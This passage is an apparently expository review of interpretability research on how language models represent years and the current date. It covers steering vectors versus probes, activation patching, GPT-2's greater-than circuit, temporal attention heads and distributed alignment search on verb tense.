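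An and colleagues tried to separate period from style. They collected sentences with the same meaning in the styles of different periods, found the main directions in which the sentences' activations differ, and removed those directions from the steering vectors. In the base model, leakage then fell slightly, from 0.193 to 0.169 on a set of prompts about modern science and technology. In Gemma it rose from 0.276 to 0.359. For the oldest periods, removing style made leakage noticeably worse. An and colleagues conclude that current models can't fully separate when a text comes from and how people wrote at the time. The study does not appear to compare these vectors with random ones, so it is unclear how much of the change in content would come from adding any vector. The study is better evidence that a model's activations contain a usable mixture of period, language and style than that the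 model uses a date.

### Why a good probe can steer badly

The weights of the best probe may not be a good direction to steer along, because they both pick up the year and cancel out other things that vary along the same direction.

Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, *(a, b)*, where *a* is a work's year plus a measure of its fame, and *b* is the fame alone. The best probe is *a − b*, which gives the year exactly. Adding (10, 0) would raise the year by ten without changing the fame. But the probe's weights are (1, −1), so steering along them until the probe's reading rises by ten years means adding (5, −5). This also lowers *b* by 5, as if the work had become more obscure. If later layers compute the year from *a* alone, the model's answer will move by only five years.

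The covariance of each number with the year is a better choice here, because it measures how activations differ between earlier and later works. Modell's vectors *u₁*, *u₂* and *u₃* are covariances of this kind, which is one reason to expect them to steer better than a probe's weights. If fame is unrelated to the year, the covariance vector points along (1, 0), as it should. But if newer works also tend to be more famous, by half a unit per year, it points along (1.5, 0.5), and moving a work ten years later also makes it 5 units more famous. Neither the covariance nor the probe's weights isolate the year when other properties change with it.

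Sadeghi and Becker compared the two choices systematically, for truthfulness and for positive or negative sentiment. These are yes-or-no properties, so the counterpart of the covariance with the year is the difference *d* between the average activations of the two classes. They tried a series of directions proportional to

*w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹d*

where *Σ* describes how activations vary within each class. A small *λ* gives a direction that corrects for this variation, as a good probe does. As *λ* grows, *w* turns toward the plain difference *d*.

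They used each direction both to probe and to steer models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. To avoid favoring directions that simply changed the model more, they compared all of them at the same level of side effects, measured by how much steering changed the model's next-token predictions after 200 unrelated sentences. In all six combinations of model and property, the best direction for steering was closer to *d* than the best direction for probing was. The best probes ranked a positive example above a negative one 96% to 98% of the time, compared with 60% to 89% for *d*. For truthfulness, steering along the best probe had 21% to 64% of the effect of steering along *d*.

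Results for sentiment were less clear. The best probe steered about as well as *d*, and a direction between them steered 27% to 56% better than *d*. Much of this gain disappeared when Sadeghi and Becker used the same kind of text for probing and steering. But the general pattern held in 59 of 60 combinations when they repeated the comparison at ten depths in each model. Heinzerling and Inui had found a hint of the same thing with dates. The direction most closely related to the model's answers about birth years was not the one that shifted its answer for Popper most consistently.

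The comparison would be easy to repeat for years, because the ridge regression formula given earlier, *(AᵀA + λI)⁻¹Aᵀy*, has the same form. If the activations and years are measured from their averages, *Aᵀy* is proportional to the covariance between them. Raising the penalty *λ* turns the probe's weights toward this covariance but makes its predictions somewhat less accurate. A researcher could fit date probes with a range of penalties and steer with each, scaled so that the side effects are the same size. If the most accurate probe failed to move the answer but one with a larger penalty moved it to the intended year, the failure would have come from the choice of direction and would not show that the model ignores the year.

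## Tracing a written year to the output

A researcher constructs a steering vector, and the model may never produce anything like it by itself. Activation patching instead replaces an activation with one that the same model computed for a different year. Repeating this swap in different places can also show how a year in the prompt reaches the answer.

### Swapping one activation

The correct completion of "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for" is Real Madrid, and the correct completion of "In 2020, Cristiano Ronaldo played for" is Juventus. A researcher first runs the model on the 2010 prompt and saves its activations. The researcher then runs the 2020 prompt but replaces the activation at one token and one layer with the one saved from the 2010 prompt, and the model computes everything after that as usual. Because the prompts differ only in the year, any change in the answer must come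 from information about the year in that one activation.

The change is easiest to measure in logits, the scores that the model converts into probabilities. Let *m* be the logit of Real Madrid minus the logit of Juventus. The share of the gap between the two prompts that the swap closes is

*R = (m_patched − m_2020) / (m_2010 − m_2020)*

If *m* is 4 for the 2010 prompt, −2 for the 2020 prompt and 1 after the swap, *R* is 3/6, or 0.5. A value of 1 would mean the model answers as if the prompt had said 2010. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) recommends logits or log probabilities because plain probabilities exaggerate effects near a threshold.

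Researchers can also disturb a prompt by adding random noise to its token vectors. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) compares this method with replacing the tokens. Adding noise may show that a year matters, but replacing the year with another one gives a natural prompt with its own correct answer, so researchers can check whether the output moves to that answer.

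Niwa and colleagues swapped activations at the last token of the subject's name, here "Ronaldo". This raised the logit of the right answer for the saved year, lowered that of the right answer for the prompt's own year, and barely changed those of the answers for other years. General damage would be unlikely to have such a selective effect. The swap had the strongest effect in the middle layers.

They also checked whether the swap simply adds "2010" in the same way for every name. They used other subjects to estimate the usual difference between the activations for two years. Adding that difference instead of swapping produced at most about a quarter of the effect. The activation at "Ronaldo" therefore seems to represent something like "Ronaldo in 2010". This is a problem for steering, because a single direction fitted across many names may capture little more than the quarter of the effect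 that the names share.

### Following one path

A patched activation affects every later component that reads it. Path patching limits the change to a chosen path. Suppose component A outputs a number *a*, component B reads it and outputs 2*a*, and the model's output is their sum, 3*a*. Let *a* be 1 for the original prompt and 0 for the altered one. Patching A along both paths changes the output from 3 to 0. Patching only the direct path from A to the output leaves B with the original *a*, so the output is 0 + 2 = 2. Patching only the path through B gives 1 + 0 = 1. Therefore, a third of A's effect is direct and two thirds passes through B.

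Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) used this method in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* to trace a written year through GPT-2 small. The model has 12 layers, numbered 0 to 11. Each layer has 12 attention heads and one multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately.

### The greater-than circuit

Hanna and colleagues used prompts of the form "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". A war can't end before it starts, so the next token should be a number above 32. GPT-2 splits 1732 into "17" and "32", but 1700 is a single token, so they left out single-token years.

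If the start year ends in *s* and the model gives the two-digit number *y* a probability *p_y*, the two measures are

*probability difference = (sum of p_y for y > s) − (sum of p_y for y ≤ s)*

*cutoff sharpness = p_(s+1) − p_(s−1)*

A model that always answered 99 would have a perfect probability difference without using the start year, but its cutoff sharpness would be zero for almost every start year. Over 10,000 prompts, GPT-2 averaged a probability difference of 81.7% and a cutoff sharpness of 6.0%, and its most probable answer was always valid.

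Hanna and colleagues made the altered prompts by changing the last two digits of the start year to 01, as in "from the year 1701 to the year 17". They patched the direct path from each of the 144 heads and 12 MLPs to the logits, one at a time. The MLPs in layers 8 to 11 mattered most, along with head 9.1 (head 1 in layer 9). Only attention can bring "32" to the last token, so they next looked for components that act through these MLPs. They found that head 9.1 feeds MLP 9 and that heads 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8 and 8.11 feed MLP 8.

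These seven heads attend from the end of the prompt to the last two digits of the start year. Hanna and colleagues measured each component's contribution by multiplying its output by the matrix that GPT-2 uses to compute logits. The heads raise the logit of the start number, here 32. MLPs 9 and 10 raise the logits of the numbers above it, and MLP 11 raises those of roughly the next 50. MLP 8 works mostly through the later MLPs, since patching its direct path lowered performance by 14% and patching its indirect paths by 39%.

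No single neuron can make the comparison, because a neuron's value only scales a fixed set of preferences, while the cutoff has to move with the start year. But adding together the ten most important of MLP 10's 3,072 neurons gives a rough version of the comparison.

Hanna and colleagues call the heads, the MLPs and the connections between them a circuit. To test it, they supplied the original prompt only along the circuit's paths and the 01 prompt everywhere else. The probability difference was 72.7%, which they report as 89.5% of the original, although their figures give 89.0%. The cutoff was slightly sharper than before, at 8%. When they swapped the two prompts, the probability difference fell to −36.6%. In the terms of *How to use and interpret activation patching*, the first experiment tests whether the circuit is sufficient and the second whether it is necessary.

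If the patch had only disrupted the computation and left every number equally likely, the average would be about zero. The actual average, −36.6%, is far below that, as we would expect if GPT-2 answered as though the war had started in 1701. The circuit therefore meets the standard for causal use, because changing its input changes the output as a different start year would. The share recovered depends on what counts as complete failure, and the circuit recovers about 92% when measured from −36.6% instead of zero.

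Hanna and colleagues found that the activations entering MLP 8 are arranged in order of start year, much like the timelines that probes recover. But removing the dimensions that show this order had little effect. Erasing the year from the heads' outputs with LEACE, the erasure method described earlier, lowered the probability difference only from 81.7% to 64.7%. This is likely because the heads pass on something close to the token "32" itself. The MLPs could then recognise each number separately, without using a direction along which the numbers increase.

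Niwa and colleagues found that in their larger models, too, attention brings the year to the last token and MLPs turn it into an answer. They replaced the signal that attention carries directly from the year to the last token with the signal for another year, which closed 37% to 49% of the gap between the two answers. When they also held the MLPs at the last token to their original outputs, the replacement closed at most 1% of the gap.

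### A year or a number?

The start year in these prompts is also a number, and the comparison would give the same result if GPT-2 did not represent it as a date. Hanna and colleagues tested the circuit on other prompts, which the table below shows with 32 as the example. The last column gives the share of GPT-2's performance that the original circuit recovers.

| Prompt | Sensible answer | GPT-2's answer | Share recovered |
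|---|---|---|---|
| "The war started in the year 1732 and ended in the year 17" | Above 32 | Above 32 | 98.8% |
| "The price of that watch ranges from $ 1732 to $ 17" | Above 32 | Above 32 | 88.9% |
| "1599, 1607, 1633, 1679, 1732, 17" | Above 32 | Above 32 | 67.8% |
| "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17" | Below 32 | Above 32 | Over 90% |
| "The war lasted from the year 732 BC to the year 7" | Below 32 | Above 32 | Over 90% |

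The circuit works almost as well for prices as for years, so it isn't specific to dates. The BC prompt is stronger evidence that GPT-2 follows the size of the number. A war that began in 732 BC might end in 720 BC, but GPT-2 gives more probability to numbers like 740, which are earlier dates. GPT-2 also tends to continue short random lists of numbers with a larger number, and it uses the same circuit to do so.

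The circuit also does not work for all number comparisons. Given "1732 is smaller than 17", GPT-2 repeats 32 and uses entirely different components. Hanna and colleagues leave open whether the MLPs have memorised which numbers follow which.

The century is missing from the circuit too. Every prompt ends in "17", and the 01 prompts change only the last two digits of the starting year, so the search could not have found components that carry the century. GPT-2 does seem to use the century, because when the researchers removed the final "17", 94% of the probability among the top 100 tokens went to valid continuations. The quantity they traced is therefore better described as a two-digit number than as a year.

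Other models and methods give similar hints. van Adrichem and colleagues changed the verb tense in OLMo2 using distributed alignment search, which learns what part of an activation to swap. In early layers, a four-digit number from a sentence unrelated to time could stand in for a year in over 90% of cases. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) split GPT-2's MLPs into smaller units and had a language model label the units important for greater-than, based on the text that most activates each one. The language model labeled two of the top three units in layer 10 "numeric/year", and gave units in earlier layers labels such as "quantity" and "measure/unit". These labels are guesses from 20 passages each, but they too suggest a mixture of dates and amounts.

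### Later work on the circuit

Greater-than has become a standard test for programs that search for circuits automatically, such as *IBCircuit* (2026) and *EAP-GP* (2025). *EAP-GP* also applied its search to GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 XL. *Beyond Components* (2025) looked inside heads 9.1 and 6.9 and found that several separate directions in each head help it attend to the start number. This supports the role Hanna and colleagues gave these heads, and suggests that a single head can be divided into smaller useful units.

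Some later papers describe the circuit differently from the original. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) lists eight heads, one more than the original. The additional head, 6.1, appears in the original paper only as an extra that GPT-2 uses for the list of numbers. *What Survives Distillation?* (2026) reports that DistilGPT-2, a compressed version with half as many layers, keeps 87.7% of the circuit's performance, even though it has no MLPs 8 to 11. But the paper includes a layer 1 head that isn't in the original circuit, and it attributes the comparison to heads in the late layers, whereas Hanna and colleagues traced it to MLPs. The result is therefore better evidence that the ability survives compression than that any particular part of the circuit does.

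### Temporal heads

*Does Time Have Its Place?* looked for attention heads that matter for facts that change over time, using prompts such as "In 1999, Lionel Messi was a member of sports team", but not for facts that stay the same. Its method uses gradients to estimate how much each connection in the model contributes to the right answer for a given year, and keeps the connections above a threshold. The researchers applied it to sports teams, presidents, chief executives and defence budgets in 1999, 2004 and 2009, and to unchanging facts such as the colour of a fruit's inside and the value of a Roman numeral.

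In Llama-2-7b-chat, heads 15.0 and 18.3 appeared in nearly all the circuits for time-dependent facts and in none of the circuits for other facts. The researchers call these temporal heads, and found one each in Qwen1.5-7B-Chat and Phi-3-mini. They then set the heads' outputs to zero. For both kinds of facts, the table gives the probability, in percent, of the right answer when the model chooses from a list of candidates. For TriviaQA, a general quiz, it gives the F1 score.

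| Model | Heads removed | Time-dependent facts | Time-independent facts | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 15.0, 18.3 | 29.7 → 25.6 | 61.8 → 61.7 | 55.4 → 54.9 |
| Qwen1.5-7B-Chat | 17.15 | 22.4 → 19.8 | 62.7 → 62.6 | 49.7 → 49.5 |
| Phi-3-mini | 10.13 | 35.4 → 26.0 | 59.8 → 60.6 | 46.8 → 46.2 |

The probability drops noticeably only for time-dependent facts, as we would expect if these heads carry dates. But almost the whole drop in Phi-3-mini comes from one category, defence budgets, where the probability fell from 73.7% to 11.5%. Without that category, the average falls only from 29.1% to 28.4%. About half of the drop in Llama 2 comes from a category of 33 questions about the most popular film of the year. Questions about sports teams, the paper's leading example, fell only from 41.9% to 40.0%.

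After the ablation, Llama 2 gave more probability to presidents from other years. Every candidate answer was correct for some year in the range, so any mistake would have looked like confusion about the date. The paper also reports no comparison with randomly chosen heads. In the comparison described earlier, Niwa and colleagues found that time-sensitive heads mattered less than random ones, but they chose those heads differently and used other models, so their result doesn't refute the claim about temporal heads.

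The circuits are also much less complete than the one for greater-than. The paper scores each circuit from 0 to 100 on how well it reproduces the full model, and the time-dependent circuits in Llama 2 average 54.6. The score falls exponentially with lost performance. With the paper's default settings, a circuit that has lost almost all its performance still scores about 37, and a score of 54.6 means keeping roughly 39% of the full model's performance.

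When the researchers replaced "In 2004" with phrases like "In the year the Summer Olympics were held in Athens", the same heads appeared in the circuits, though less strongly and sometimes below the usual threshold. These heads had not appeared for Roman numerals or for the number of sides of a shape, so the researchers conclude that the heads respond to time and not just to digits. That is plausible, but the circuits for presidents with worded dates scored only 40.3, equivalent to keeping about 9% of performance. A better test would be to remove the heads and check whether answers to the worded prompts change.

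The most persuasive experiment adds a date instead of removing one. The researchers saved a head's values at the date in prompts that the model answered correctly, averaged them, and added them at the date in a prompt that it got wrong. In one case, this corrected the answer for Russia's president in 2009 from Vladimir Putin to Dmitry Medvedev. They tried this with every head, which is a better control than the ablations had, and the temporal heads succeeded most often in Llama 2 and Qwen. In Phi-3-mini, adding the values had hardly any effect.

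When Govindan and colleagues applied the same search to Gemma 2 2B, they found temporal heads in layers 0, 2 and 7, much earlier than in Llama 2. They also found features in the layer 14 MLP that respond to particular periods, which this search does not detect. Even if temporal heads are real, they are probably only one part of how a model uses a date.

### What a circuit adds to steering

Modell's steering experiment showed that changing a work's date at its title stops affecting the answer after about layer 15, but the explanation for this was a guess. For GPT-2, the circuit provides a reason. All seven heads that carry the start number to the end of the prompt are in layers 5 to 9, so changing the activation at "32" in layer 10 should have little effect on the end year, even if a probe can still read the number there. The circuit also suggests that a monitor would work better at the last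 token, where it could read the number that the MLPs are about to compare.

Path patching also creates artificial conditions, because it mixes activations from two prompts, which never happens in normal use. Swapping only part of an activation can produce false positives.

A circuit also covers only what differs between the two prompts. The greater-than circuit explains how GPT-2, a small model, chooses two digits at the end of a few kinds of sentence, but not how it chooses between "was" and "will" after "In 1732 there". A researcher would have to trace that choice separately and might find that it depends on different components. Niwa and colleagues studied larger models, but only in English, with facts that the models already knew and with the year always placed before the subject. The order matters because in "Cristiano Ronaldo in 2010 played for", the year comes too late to affect the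 activation at "Ronaldo", so it has to reach the answer some other way.

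## The current year in verb tense and in direct answers

In the greater-than prompts, GPT-2 compares the end year with a start year in the same sentence. The prompt "In 1960 there" has no second year, so whether a model continues with "was" or "will" must depend on what it learned in training about which years are past. Van Adrichem and colleagues investigated how models make this choice, and whether they rely on the same information when asked what year it is.

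### Two ways to measure the current year

Let *p_y(past)* be the total probability that a model gives to "was" and "were" after "In *y* there", and *p_y(future)* the total for "is", "are" and "will". The associative current year is the first *y* for which

*p_y(past) < p_y(future)*

Present-tense verbs count toward the future because English uses them for both. "In 2025 there is" could introduce an election that hasn't happened yet.

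The researchers measured which year 13 base models treat as current. Base models are trained only to continue text, not to follow instructions. On average, the measured year differs by 0.85 years from the year in which the model's training data ends. An earlier method, which finds the month whose version of a set of documents the model predicts best, is off by 2.71 years on the same models.

The average error makes the measure look slightly better than it is. The training data ends in 2020 for five of the models and in 2023 for the other eight, so always guessing 2023 would be off by only 15/13, or about 1.15 years, on average. More convincingly, the measure separates the two groups, with an associative year of 2019 or 2020 for the five older models and 2021 to 2024 for the eight newer ones. Eight of the 13 estimates are too early and only one is too late, probably because people keep writing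 about a year in the past tense long after it ends, so the training data contains few past-tense sentences about its last year or two.

The declarative current year is the year a model gives when asked directly. The researchers used ten prompts, such as "As of today, what is the year?", and averaged the answers. They gave base models sentences to complete instead, such as "Today, the year is". The answers from the base version of OLMo2-1B averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years. After supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example instructions and responses, the model answered 2023 to all ten prompts.

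### What each year depends on in training

OLMo2's developers trained it first on a large collection of web text and then on a smaller, higher-quality one. Van Adrichem and colleagues sampled both collections and counted the verbs that follow the phrase "In [year] there". Present and future verbs become more common than past verbs at 2020 in the first collection and at 2024 in the second. The associative year of OLMo2-7B was 2022 after the first stage of training and 2024 after the second. For OLMo2-1B, it was 2021 and 2023.

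The associative year may therefore reflect only which verbs usually follow each year. A model could learn that "was" follows 1960 and "will" follows 2040 without representing 2024 as the present.

If the model instead worked out an event's date and compared it with the present, naming the event should work as well as writing the year. The researchers tried 29 phrases such as "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there", for events from 2010 to 2028. Past verbs were always more probable, even for future events, in both sizes of OLMo2, before and after fine-tuning. This fits the idea that models learn verbs for particular phrases, but the test is weak because only a handful of the phrases name events that fall after the training data ends and that people could have written about in advance. One phrase, about the election campaign "won by Trump", also appears twice, once for 2016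 and once for 2024.

The declarative year comes from fine-tuning. When the researchers fine-tuned OLMo2-1B on data from which they had removed every example containing a number of 1000 or more, the model answered 2021 to every prompt that elicited a year. Learning to follow instructions was enough to make the answers agree, but not to produce 2023, the most common year in the full fine-tuning data. The model also gave its answer a probability of 19%, compared with 47.5% after fine-tuning on the full data.

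### Swapping part of an activation

Van Adrichem and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS) to find where a model represents the distinction between past and future years. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced DAS in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. DAS learns a set of directions and replaces only the part of an activation that lies along them, whereas activation patching replaces the whole activation.

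Suppose an activation stores two facts, *c*, which is −1 for a past year and +1 for a future one, and *d*, which is +1 if the coming verb should be singular and −1 if it should be plural. The model mixes them across two numbers:

*x₁ = 0.8c − 0.6d*

*x₂ = 0.6c + 0.8d*

A past year with a singular verb gives (−1.4, 0.2), and a future year with a plural verb gives (1.4, −0.2). We want to change the first prompt (the base) from a past year to a future one while keeping its verb singular. Copying *x₁* from the second prompt (the source) gives (1.4, 0.2). Then *c* is 1.24, but *d* drops from 1 to −0.68, so the verb would also become plural. Copying both numbers would also make the verb plural.

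Projecting an activation onto the direction *u* = (0.8, 0.6) gives exactly *c*. We can therefore change the base's projection to match the source's and leave the rest alone:

*h′ = h_base + (u·h_source − u·h_base) u*

The result is (0.2, 1.4), which stands for a future year with a singular verb.

In a real model, nobody knows *u* in advance. The researcher states a hypothesis, here that the year determines verb tense, and predicts from it what the model should write after each swap. DAS then adjusts *u* by gradient descent to make those outputs more probable, without changing the model's weights. To swap more than one direction, DAS learns a rotation of the whole activation and replaces several of the rotated coordinates. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the method as activation patching in a transformed basis. Researchers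 score DAS by interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of new swaps after which the model gives the output that the hypothesis predicts.

To show why the rotation is useful, Geiger and colleagues trained a small network to judge whether two pairs of objects have the same relation, meaning that the objects are identical in both pairs or different in both. DAS found directions for the two intermediate judgements with an IIA of up to 100%, while swapping individual neurons reached at most 73%.

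### A direction that changes the verb

Van Adrichem and colleagues ran DAS on OLMo2-7B with years from 1000 to 4000, keeping only prompts for which the model already chose the right tense. They fitted one direction at a time for every token and layer, using 20,480 pairs of prompts for training and 1,024 for testing. In 86% of the pairs, the two years called for different tenses. At the last token of the year, they found a single direction in each of layers 4 to 22 that controls the tense.

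They also ran five controls. In the first two, they swapped a randomly chosen direction or fitted DAS to an untrained copy of OLMo2-7B. In the others, they kept the learned directions but changed the prompts. They took the source activation from phrases like "In summary there", or from a four-digit number in a sum such as "4 - 3 + 1741 is", or wrote the whole prompt in capitals. The table gives the IIA in percent for some of the layers:

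| Layer | Random direction | Untrained model | Words that aren't years | Numbers in sums | Capitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 74 |
| 8 | 14 | 0 | 1 | 91 | 67 |
| 12 | 14 | 0 | 2 | 87 | 61 |
| 16 | 14 | 0 | 46 | 72 | 51 |
| 18 | 14 | 0 | 45 | 62 | 41 |
| 20 | 14 | 0 | 14 | 35 | 39 |
| 22 | 14 | 0 | 39 | 35 | 39 |

The 14% for random directions is exactly the share of pairs in which both years call for the same tense. In those pairs, the right answer after the swap is the one the model would have given anyway. Swapping a random direction apparently doesn't change the tense, so an IIA of 14% means no effect. If a swap changes a share *s* of the verbs it should change and none of the others, the IIA is 0.14 + 0.86*s*. With the same mix of pairs, the 74% for capitals in layer 4 would mean the swap changed 70% of the verbs it should have changed, and the 41% in layer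 18 would mean 31%.

The untrained model's score of 0% is probably uninformative. It is lower than the 14% for a swap that does nothing, and a model that always wrote "was" would also score above zero. The untrained model likely never writes any of the five verbs, because its most probable next token is an arbitrary one out of tens of thousands. This is inferred from the score, and the researchers don't report it. If so, the control doesn't test whether DAS can create a direction for tense out of random structure. Geiger and colleagues tested whether DAS can create a direction in random networks with only two possible outputs. DAS couldn't raise the IIA above chance in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16 input numbers. A fairer control for OLMo2 would compare the untrained model's probabilities for past and future verbs and ignore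 all other tokens.

Swapping in part of a phrase without a year, such as "In summary", changed the tense of nearly half the sentences about past years in layers 16 and 18. The researchers point out that the highest score, 46%, is below random guessing. But a swap that did nothing would score 0%, not 50%, because they used only base prompts with past verbs and source phrases that lead to present verbs. The directions in these layers seem to carry something less specific than a year.

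In layer 4, a number from a sum changes the verb as reliably as a year should. But all nine numbers tested lie between 1066 and 2001, so as years they would all be in the past. The test shows that such numbers can put the verb in the past tense, but not that a number like 2741 would put it in the future tense.

### A category, not a year

The researchers call the subspace "year-type". It needs to carry only a category, because DAS learned only from the tense, and replacing 1700 with 1900 should not change the verb. In the toy model from the first section, DAS with these labels would find *f*, the number that switches from −1 to +1 in 2024. Swapping *f* would give an IIA of 100%, even though *f* has the same value for 1700 and 1900.

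The experiment also gives little evidence about where the switch between past and future lies. Of the years from 1000 to 4000, only the 24 from 2000 to 2023 are past years that don't begin with 1. If the prompts covered the range evenly, a direction that only registered whether the first digit is 1 would classify over 99% of the years correctly. Drawing both years of each pair from, say, 2010 to 2040 would show whether the direction separates 2023 from 2024.

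Alternatively, the direction may carry more than a category. Geiger and colleagues found an example in BERT, which they had fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence implies another when the two differ in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". Using DAS, they found a subspace that seemed to represent whether the first word implies the second, with an IIA of 100%. But when they ran DAS again inside that subspace, they could separate it almost perfectly into representations of the two words' identities. Similarly, the direction in OLMo2 might represent each year's position on a timeline, with later layers determining which positions count as past. Setting the projection to a series of values between those for 1950 and 2050, and recording where the verb changes, would help distinguish these possibilities. So would asking the model after a swap which year comes next, since the right answer depends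 on the exact year.

Whichever of these is true, the direction represents the year written in the text, so swapping it doesn't change the model's current year. If the model has simply learned a tense for each year, there may be no activation in "In 1960 there" that a researcher could edit to change the current year from 2024 to 2034.

### Tense without a date

A swap could also change the verb by acting on tense directly. A model needs to keep track of tense in English even when a sentence doesn't mention a date. In *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) found directions that track tense in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They averaged the activations for sentences in the past, present and future, then corrected each average for how the activations vary within that tense. The three resulting directions were roughly at right angles to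 one another.

They then asked the models to write a sentence about anything and added one of the directions at every step. The output was a proper sentence in the intended tense 94% of the time for Llama and 96% for Qwen. Success fell to 73% at best when the prompt contained examples that called for a different tense. Steering also tended to change the topic. When the researchers steered Llama toward the past, a sentence about the sun shining in the sky became one about the sun shining on a wedding day.

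Adding such a direction to "In 1960 there" might well change "was" to "will" without making the model treat 1960 as a future year. We can't tell this apart from a change of date by looking only at the verb. In OLMo2's early layers, the DAS direction probably isn't purely a tense direction, because numbers from sums can change the verb there, while phrases like "In summary" have almost no effect. From layer 16 on, these phrases do have an effect and the numbers have less, as we would expect if the model had begun to turn the year into a tense by then. The change across layers isn't steady, though, since the score for the phrases falls back to 14% in layer 20.

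Klerings and colleagues leave open whether a model has one representation of the past that covers both "he was" and "yesterday". If it does, date and tense are less distinct than they seem. A researcher could check by fitting tense directions in OLMo2 on sentences without dates and measuring how closely the DAS directions align with them. They could also test the swap on a question whose answer doesn't depend on tense, such as whether a person born in the given year could be alive today.

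### Knocking out layers

Van Adrichem and colleagues also used knockouts to find which parts of OLMo2-7B affect tense. Each knockout set the output of either attention or the MLPs to zero at one token, over five consecutive layers. They measured the effect on tense as *|D_before − D_after|*, where *D* is *p(past) − p(future)*. Over 70 prompts, the largest effects came from early layers at the year's tokens and from late layers at the last token. This agrees with the DAS results and resembles the route that the start year takes in GPT-2's greater-than circuit. Knockouts at the year's last digit had a larger effect for future years than for past ones.

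For the declarative year, they used four prompts: "What is the current year?", "Current year:", "What is the date today?" and "Date today:". Each prompt had ten versions, which began with different examples to get the model to answer with a year. They looked only at the first of the year's two tokens, such as "202", and measured how much a knockout changed the gap between the probability of the most likely such token and the total probability of all the others.

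The results were fairly consistent across the ten versions of a prompt, but the tokens and layers that mattered differed between ways of asking. Knockouts at the first token often had the largest effect, even when that token had nothing to do with time. The researchers attribute this to attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a lot of attention whatever they contain. Removing the computation at such a token could easily disturb the whole output.

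The failure to find a common route to the declarative year is weaker evidence than the positive result for tense, and it doesn't rule out such a route. All the tense prompts have the same few words in the same order. The declarative prompts differ in length and in their examples, and those that ask for today's date contain several past dates while the others contain none. A common route could therefore pass through different tokens in different prompts. The measure also ignores the direction of the change, so it can't distinguish a knockout that changes the model's answer to another decade from one that only lowers its confidence.

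### Moving one year without the other

Stronger evidence for two separate years comes from attempts to change them. The simplest method is to write "The current year is" and a target year in the system prompt, the instructions that a model receives before a conversation. Van Adrichem and colleagues tried all 351 targets from 1900 to 2250 on a version of OLMo2-1B that they had fine-tuned with a system prompt giving the year as 2023. The declarative year matched the target in 94.6% of cases and the associative year in 1.7%. Without the fine-tuning, the figures were 50.7% and 1.4%. The associative year stayed between 2019 and 2030.

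The tense moves more than these figures suggest, because the associative year is only the first year at which the verbs switch. The researchers also report the average of −log *p* over the years 1900 to 2250, where *p* is the probability of the right tense given the target. When the target is 2223, every year up to 2222 should take a past verb. For the model without the special fine-tuning, the verbs first switch at 2023. If it had gone on to prefer present or future verbs for all 200 years from 2023 to 2222, each year would add at least log 2, or 0.69, and the average would be at least

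*200 × 0.69 / 351 ≈ 0.39*

The reported value is 0.30. If the logarithms are natural, the model must have preferred past verbs for at least 45 of those 200 years. The prompt probably affected the tense of distant years, but too unevenly for a single switching year to describe.

The other methods change the model's weights. The researchers fine-tuned eight copies of OLMo2-1B on data in which they had moved every four-digit number by a fixed amount, such as 18 years. They also used two methods of weight editing, which make a small change to a few layers to alter what the model associates with a phrase. One edit, called ROME, targeted the sentence "The current year is". The other, MEMIT, targeted the verbs that follow individual years. Each cell gives the declarative year followed by the associative year:

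| Target | Shifted fine-tuning | Edit to the stated year (ROME) | Edit to verb tense (MEMIT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 1988, 2020 | 1988, 2023 | 2023, 1988 |
| 2005 | 2005, 2020 | 2005, 2023 | 2023, 1999 |
| 2008 | 2008, 2020 | 2008, 2022 | 2023, 2005 |
| 2017 | 2017, 2020 | 2017, 2022 | 2022, 2017 |
| 2029 | 2030, 2029 | 2029, 2022 | 2023, 2029 |
| 2041 | 2041, 2040 | 2041, 2020 | 2023, 2041 |
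| 2058 | 2058, 2050 | 2058, 2022 | 2023, 2060 |
| 2223 | 2223, 2022 | 2223, 2020 | 2022, 2223 |

Each edit changes the year it targets and leaves the other nearly unchanged. This double dissociation is the paper's best evidence that the two years don't depend on a single stored value.

Shifted fine-tuning moves the declarative year to within a year of every target, but it moves the associative year only forward. The associative year is 2020 for all four targets before 2023, so its closeness to the 2017 target is a coincidence. For the 2041 and 2058 targets, it reaches 2040 and 2050. This is plausibly because, to move the present back to 1988, the model would have to unlearn a huge number of past-tense sentences about the 1990s and 2000s, whereas it has read much less about the 2030s. The shift of 200 years may fail because it leaves few examples about the decades just after 2023, where the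 verbs first switch tense.

The success of MEMIT doesn't show that the model has a single current year that an edit can move. The researchers trained the edit on 80% of the years between the old switching point and the target, using phrases such as "During 1995 she", so they taught the model a new tense for most of those years individually. If a single threshold determined the tense, editing only a few of those years should be able to change the tense for the rest.

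### Gemma and Qwen

Van Adrichem and colleagues repeated the system-prompt test on larger and more recent models. The table gives the percentage of the 351 targets that each year matched exactly:

| Model | Declarative year | Associative year |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 100.0 | 15.7 |
| Gemma3-1B | 28.8 | 1.4 |
| Gemma3-4B | 23.1 | 39.9 |
| Gemma3-12B | 98.6 | 31.1 |
| Gemma3-27B | 29.6 | 25.6 |
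| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 57.0 | 0.3 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 34.5 | 36.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 100.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100.0 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 100.0 | 53.3 |

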